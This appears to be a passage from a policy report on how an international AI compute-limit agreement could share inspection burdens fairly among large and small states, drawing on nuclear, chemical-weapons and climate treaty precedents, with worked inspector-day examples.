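A government that objects to its rank in an agreement may consider benefits irrelevant, much as Trivedi dismissed the idea of compensation for non-proliferation. Free computing time would not give a state a vote on the council that limits its AI training or remove a foreign inspector's power to refuse a run. Accepting it could even make the state appear to have agreed to unequal status in return.

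The history of the NPT supports this objection. Developing countries have taken part in technical cooperation for decades and have complained about the five nuclear-weapon states throughout. Pakistan's recent warning about gatekeeping also concerned who sets the pace of AI development, which no amount of aid would change.

But many governments have put access first. At the UN in September 2026, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo focused on skills, funding and technology, and Stauffacher believes that for most states, getting access to AI is a more pressing problem than governing it. The G-77 and China call the transfer of nuclear technology to developing countries the IAEA's main statutory function, ahead of inspection. Telling a government that needs hospitals and electricity to care more about its rank would be condescending.

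Governments can want both material benefits and a say in decisions, and a state with no compute and few engineers may find it hard to use a vote well. Dennis and colleagues suggest treating a say in decisions as a further benefit to share, alongside chips and money. They cite a UN count of 118 countries that took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. The leading powers could share votes without giving up chips or spreading dangerous capability, though they may be more reluctant to share votes than computing time.

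## Equal treatment: whether verification burdens can be symmetric

A government that asks for equal treatment under an AI agreement could mean any of five things:

- **Same rule:** the text puts the same duties on every state.
- **Same effort per state:** inspectors spend as many days in one country as in another.
- **Effort in proportion to compute:** a state with ten times as many chips gets ten times as much inspection.
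- **Same right to inspect:** every state can have the others inspected on the same terms.
- **Same access to results:** every state learns the same things from the inspections, whoever carries them out.

Two governments can both demand a symmetric burden and still want very different agreements.

### Three states and 10,000 inspector-days

Suppose three states join an agreement. The large one has 10 million H100-equivalents, the medium one 100,000 and the small one 1,000. The inspectorate has 10,000 inspector-days a year to divide among them, about two-thirds of the 14,777 days that the IAEA spent in the field worldwide in 2024.

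| Inspector-days per year | Large state | Medium state | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| In proportion to compute | 9,900 | 99 | 1 |
| In proportion to the square root of compute | 9,009 | 901 | 90 |

Under an equal split, the small state would bear 10,000 times the large state's burden per chip. It would have nine inspectors present every day of the year, perhaps all in one building. The large state, which could train a frontier model fastest, would have no more inspectors than the small one.

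If inspection days are divided in proportion to chips, the small state gets one a year. That is too few if the training limit is $10^{24}$ FLOP, because 1,000 H100s can reach that in about a month, and the state could finish a dozen forbidden runs a year. With a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP, one visit a year would be plenty. A strict limit therefore requires inspecting small states much more than their share of the world's chips would suggest.

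No schedule can satisfy both measures unless the three states have the same amount of compute. Nuclear inspection has a compromise. The standard safeguards agreement sets a ceiling on routine inspections, and the IAEA can stay below it depending on the form of the material, the country's fuel cycle and the quality of its own controls. For a plant that handles plutonium, the ceiling is usually

$$D_{\max} = 30\sqrt{E}$$

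where $D_{\max}$ is inspector-days per year and $E$ is the plutonium in kilograms. A plant with 400 kg could get up to 600 days, and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200, so four times the material only doubles the ceiling.

The last row of the table applies the same idea to chips. The small state would get 90 inspector-days a year, enough for two inspectors to spend 11 days there every quarter. It would still bear 100 times the large state's burden per chip, but most of the inspectors would be in the large state.

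An equal right to inspect can also burden small states more than large ones. Suppose each state may request ten inspections a year, and a large state has 100 data centers while a small state has one. The large state could have the small state's only site inspected ten times a year, while the small state could have at most a tenth of the large state's sites inspected. The small state might also lack staff who know which sites to choose.

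Equal access to results would expose the large state more, because it has more secrets. The small state might reveal the address of a university cluster and in return learn how a leading company organizes its training.

### Inspections in the nuclear-weapon states

The five nuclear-weapon states accept some safeguards voluntarily, partly to answer the charge that the NPT is discriminatory. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of nuclear policy, lists the facilities involved in 2024: three each in France and the United Kingdom, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. That makes ten, out of the 1,388 facilities and other locations that the IAEA had under safeguards:

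$$\frac{10}{1{,}388} \approx 0.7\%$$

The agency does not publish how many inspections it does in these five countries, so their share of the total is unknown. It is probably higher than 0.7%, since a reprocessing plant takes far more work to inspect than a university laboratory. Even so, the five have more than half of the world's power reactors, and only one of those reactors, in China, is on the list.

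The IAEA is partly responsible for the low number. In 2024 it chose to inspect only three of the 17 French facilities open to regular inspection. That choice is sensible because the nuclear-weapon states may lawfully make weapons and can withdraw material from safeguards under their agreements, so an inspector at a French reactor has little to find.

The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties nevertheless wants all five nuclear-weapon states to accept full safeguards, so that inspectors can collect baseline data for disarmament, check that the five are not helping others to get nuclear weapons, and prevent any more civil material from going into weapons.

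The baseline data is the best of these reasons, because nobody can verify that a country has given up its plutonium without knowing how much it had. The last purpose would need a new rule. Full safeguards would also be expensive, because they would roughly double the number of power reactors on the agency's list, before counting any military plants.

The non-aligned group wants the same inspections for every country but higher payments from richer ones. In the same paper, it asks the IAEA to respect the "differentiated nature of the financial obligations" of its members. These positions are consistent if inspection is a duty and payment depends on means.

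If an AI agreement limited the leading powers' training too, there would no longer be a practical excuse for inspecting them lightly. An inspector in a Californian data center could find a violation, and it would probably matter more than one anywhere else.

An agreement should also not let each leading power negotiate its own version of inspection. All five nuclear-weapon states have Additional Protocols, but Hiroshima Prefecture reports that only the American one gives inspectors wider access on terms similar to those for non-nuclear-weapon states. The British and French protocols give limited access of this kind, and the Chinese and Russian ones give none.

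### One rule for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to applying the same rule to all. It bans chemical weapons for every party, including existing stockpiles. Countries that had them were required to destroy them under inspection and pay for the destruction and the inspectors, so the states that began with the most weapons carried most of the burden. The United States, the last declared possessor to finish, did so in July 2023.

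The convention also opens ordinary chemical plants to inspection. For plants handling less dangerous chemicals, it limits the number of inspections a country can receive in a year:

$$N_{\max} = \min(3 + 0.05\,S,\ 20)$$

where $S$ is the number of plant sites the country has declared. A country with 20 sites can receive four inspections, covering a fifth of its sites. One with 1,000 sites can receive 20, covering 2%. The formula is the same for everyone but up to ten times heavier per site for the smaller industry. It has not caused anything like the resentment over the NPT, perhaps because four visits a year is a small burden.

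Equality has worked less well for challenge inspections. Any party may request one anywhere in another party's territory, but in nearly 30 years none has done so. A government that suspects cheating often has intelligence it doesn't want to reveal. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence, and the accuser may have to pay if the organization's council decides the request was an abuse. A large country can withstand that embarrassment more easily than a small one that depends on the suspect for trade. Routine inspections at randomly chosen sites would avoid the problem, because no country would have to accuse another.

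The United States also made the common rule less equal through its own legislation. Its 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. It also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis, so the other parties have to rely on tests done in American laboratories. A similar rule for AI might require inspectors to test copied files only on computers in the inspected country. That could be a reasonable protection if every state had it, but not if one state gave it to itself after signing.

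### Lighter duties for states with little nuclear material

Most small states would prefer fewer inspections to equal treatment. At the end of 2024, 99 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had a small quantities protocol, which lightens their duties.

The original version of this protocol went too far by suspending the state's duty to send an initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out checks there. In 2005 the Board approved a revised text that restored both, but 15 states were still using the original at the end of 2024. The IAEA could no longer draw any conclusion about whether their nuclear material was in peaceful use. These states had the lightest verification burden, but they had no IAEA finding to reassure a suspicious neighbor. By June 2025 the number had fallen to 13, according to the IAEA.

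An exemption can also outlast the reason for it. Saudi Arabia kept its protocol until the end of 2024, although it had been building a research reactor for years.

A country with a few hundred AI chips could reasonably ask for similar relief, such as one short declaration a year and an occasional visit. It should still have to do both, or the inspectorate could not certify anything about it. The relief should also end automatically when a large shipment of chips arrives, because a few trucks can take a country from 100 chips to 10,000, whereas a reactor takes years to build.

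### Inspection between equals

Brazil and Argentina send inspectors to each other's plants through their joint agency, ABACC, and share the costs. This gives both countries the same right to inspect and the same access to the results.

The arrangement works because the two nuclear programs are fairly similar in size and neither country had nuclear weapons when the arrangement began. IAEA inspections protect other states in case the two neighbors agree to overlook each other's violations.

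Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine is now testing the symmetry between its obligations and Argentina's. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that the joint agreement between Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA provides for a special procedure, and that consultations on it are under way. The procedure is supposed to protect secrets about the submarine while still letting the IAEA carry out its verification. Argentina is not building such a submarine, so it would be agreeing to an exception that only Brazil needs.

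The United States and Russia had a stricter kind of reciprocity. Under New START, each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Scher and colleagues describe an earlier treaty on medium-range missiles that let inspectors wait outside certain factories for years. The inspectors could weigh large vehicles leaving the factories and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside. The two sides could accept such odd arrangements because each got the same access in return.

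Each could also retaliate if the other obstructed an inspection, but this protection disappeared once both had stopped inspecting. The pandemic halted the visits in March 2020. In August 2022, Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western restrictions on visas and flights kept its inspectors from reaching American sites. The United States denied this, and inspections never restarted. An equal quota of inspections does not give both sides equal access if one side's inspectors can't travel to the sites.

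The rest of the world got almost none of the detailed results from these inspections. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centers in the same way, the burden would be symmetric between them, but Kenya or Chile would learn only what the two chose to publish. A state with 1,000 chips also could not threaten to bar inspectors in return if either country broke the rules, so it would need an agency to inspect on its behalf.

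### Thresholds that bind only the largest developers

Bank regulation puts different burdens on banks without naming countries. Regulators rank the world's banks by size, complexity and connections to other banks, and the roughly 30 that score highest must hold extra capital. A bank in Brazil would face the same requirement as a New York bank with the same score. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, took a similar approach by putting extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, wherever those developers were based.

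An AI agreement could inspect only data centers above, say, 5,000 H100-equivalents. The same rule would apply to every state, and the small state in the example would have no inspections. This threshold would satisfy both the governments that want one rule and those that want the leading AI states to carry most of the burden.

It has three weaknesses:

- **Splitting.** The large state could spread its 10 million chips over 2,500 sites of 4,000 each and escape inspection completely. The rule would have to count linked sites, and perhaps each company's total, as well as single buildings.
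- **Cheaper chips.** If the same money buys twice as much computing power every two years, a budget that buys 1,000 H100-equivalents today will buy 8,000 in six years. States that joined expecting no inspectors would start to get them.
- **Better training methods.** These would make a fixed threshold too high, and lowering it would again bring in smaller states.

A small state should care who can change the threshold, even if the current one does not affect it. Advance notice of any change would at least prevent surprises.

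A threshold can also stagger duties instead of removing them. Scher and colleagues mention this as an alternative to the single 120-day deadline in the MIRI draft. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to comply in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. The leading powers would go first, and other states could watch whether they complied. But, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, governments would have more time to hide chips in small sites.

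### Common but differentiated duties

Climate treaties offer another way to treat unequal states fairly. Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", every country shares the duty to act, but richer countries do more because they caused more of the problem and can better afford to address it. If AI verification followed this principle, the United States and China might have to accept inspections first and pay for most of them.

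The idea has some support in AI policy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report led by a Chinese researcher and one based in Britain, lists countries' unequal development and unequal capacity to govern AI among the obstacles to cooperation. It recommends a UN-centered system that includes everyone.

The Kyoto Protocol shows how differentiation can go wrong. Adopted in 1997, it set binding emissions limits only for a list of industrialized countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited US emissions without also committing developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China, which had no binding limit, became the largest emitter within about ten years. Kyoto's list had the same flaw as the NPT's 1967 date: it fixed each country's class according to the past.

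The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals did better because its different treatment of countries was temporary and based on a number anyone could check. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years, and later received money to help them. After the delay, they faced the same kind of limits as other countries.

That is a better model for AI, provided the limit on training dangerous models applies to every country from the start, with no ten-year delay. Countries can safely have extra time to set up an agency or compile a register of chips, and their paperwork and fees can vary too.

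### Exceptions for sensitive sites

The leading powers would want to keep foreigners out of many of their data centers, including those of their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Article VII of the MIRI draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when they visit. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept, but admit that it might hurt its chances "if it is viewed as unfair".

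The exception is open to every state, but its effects would be very unequal. If the large state in the example declared 1% of its compute sensitive, that would cover 100,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the medium state has in total. Running at 40% of peak, they would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about seven hours and $10^{26}$ in 29 days. A gap in verification at those sites would matter more than all the chips in the small state combined.

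Whether "lighter" verification is compatible with equal treatment depends largely on whether it means less certainty or only a different method. The draft's notes say that inspectors would still have to verify that sensitive sites were not doing dangerous AI work. An agreement could make this explicit by setting one detection target for every site, such as a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run within a month. A navy could then choose sealed meters instead of visits by inspectors, but it would still have to meet the target. The IAEA's country-by-country planning already works somewhat like this, with standard targets for detecting each step toward a weapon and some freedom in how to meet them.

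If negotiators insisted on weaker verification at some sites, they could limit it to the same number of chips in every country. Limiting it to a percentage of each country's chips would give the largest exemption to the country with the most chips, which could also do the most with it.

### Secrets, scarce inspectors and dangerous knowledge

Military secrecy is a good reason to vary how inspectors check a site, but not to exempt only the leading powers. India and Brazil have military secrets too, and a smaller country might keep its defense, tax and banking systems in the same data center. Such a country may find it harder to separate sensitive work from the rest than a superpower with hundreds of sites.

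The shortage of inspectors is a stronger argument against equal effort. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, so its 14,777 field days averaged only 78 per state. It did not spread its effort evenly, and had surveillance cameras in just 33 states. The standard safeguards agreement directs it to concentrate on material that could readily be made into a weapon. Sending the same number of inspectors to every state would be formally equal, but it would leave the most dangerous plants less well watched.

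A shortage of inspectors doesn't justify inspecting the leading powers less. They have most of the chips, so they should get most of the inspectors. It also doesn't justify restricting who can request an inspection or read the findings, since states can have equal rights to do both without being visited equally often.

The hardest problem for equal access is that inspectors could learn dangerous information. The MIRI draft restricts research on more efficient training methods because they could help someone build a powerful model with fewer chips. An inspector who reviewed a frontier developer's code might learn such a method. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training facility, but they would still remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues list the possible leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

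Nuclear disarmament has the same problem. A nuclear-armed state could violate Article I of the NPT by letting an inspector from a non-nuclear-weapon state learn how a warhead is built. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on a device that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows only whether the result matches a warhead. They tested inspection procedures in 2009 using a substitute for plutonium, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and Britain the inspector.

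For AI, a sealed machine that reran declared work could serve the same purpose. Until one exists, an inspectorate could let a few specialists read the code and share only their conclusion with everyone else.

The specialists need not all be American and Chinese. A Chinese engineer who learned an American company's method could use it on a large cluster within a week, while a Kenyan engineer would first need access to enough chips. The Kenyan engineer could still sell the secret or take it to a new employer, so both pose a risk. But fear of leaks is a poor reason to admit specialists from a company's closest competitors and exclude those from everywhere else.

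### What shared inspection gives small states

The United States and China can find large data centers without international inspectors. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, power use and other evidence. Most governments have no spy satellites and few analysts who could interpret the images. Without shared inspections, they would have to rely on what one of the leading powers told them about the other.

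The IAEA already reduces this disadvantage in nuclear verification. In 2025 it acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A country with no satellites benefits whenever the agency reports on a neighbor.

Small states can therefore have good reason to want strong inspections, even if they must accept some themselves. The benefit depends on access to the results. If an AI inspectorate reported only to the United States and China, other governments would bear part of the burden without being any better informed.

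States can have equal access to an inspectorate's conclusions without seeing all of its data. Every member of the IAEA can learn the agency's conclusion about a country, but the agency keeps the underlying measurements confidential. An AI inspectorate could give all parties the same conclusions, along with how many sites it had checked, how confident it was, and which checks it had been unable to make. Knowing about the missing checks would be particularly useful to a state with no other way of finding out.

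### Provisions that meet most of the measures

Negotiators can't equalize inspection both per state and per chip, but they can compromise between those two measures and come close to equality on the other three. The provisions below would do this, though they don't cover how states vote or what they receive in return for joining.

| Provision | Measure it serves | Cost to the frontier powers |
|---|---|---|
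| The same duties at every site above a published size, with one detection target | Same rule | No blanket exemption for military or government sites |
| A minimum number of days for each state, with extra days rising more slowly than compute | A compromise on effort | By far the most inspections |
| An equal number of inspection requests for each state | Same right to inspect | Visits at the request of unfriendly governments |
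| The same conclusions for every party, with the raw data kept by the inspectorate | Same access to results | Less control over who learns of their breaches |
| Fees in proportion to compute | No direct measure, but offsets unequal effort | Most of the bill |

Money would be the easiest burden to share fairly. Suppose the inspectorate cost €171.4 million a year, the amount the IAEA planned for verification in its 2026 regular budget. If contributions were proportional to compute, the United States, with 72% of the world's total, would pay about €123 million a year, the price of a few thousand H100 chips. The inspectorate should also pay poor countries' costs of preparing declarations and hosting inspectors, because a small state would still face more inspection per chip than a large one.

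The disruption would be manageable too. In the example, the large state's 9,009 inspector-days average about 25 inspectors a day across perhaps 100 data centers. Checking military sites to the same target as commercial ones would be harder to accept and might have to wait for better monitoring devices. In the meantime, the powers could agree to a temporary exemption with a limit on chips and an expiry date, though other states would remember that Article VI of the NPT also left nuclear disarmament for later.

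The equal right to request inspections would need protection against abuse. If 190 states had one request each, a rival could persuade 30 friendly governments to use theirs against American companies in the same month. The agreement could limit how many of these inspections a state had to receive each year, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for ordinary chemical plants. A state might then try to protect itself by having friendly governments use up the limit with requests to inspect harmless sites. Choosing by lot among each quarter's requests would make this harder.

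The leading powers would probably most resist giving all states equal access to conclusions. At present, a government that detects a violation can reveal it, use it in negotiations or keep quiet to protect an ally. If all states received the conclusions together, Chile would learn of an American or Chinese breach on the same day as everyone else. The powers would lose a diplomatic advantage, but they would find it easier to persuade other states to admit inspectors.
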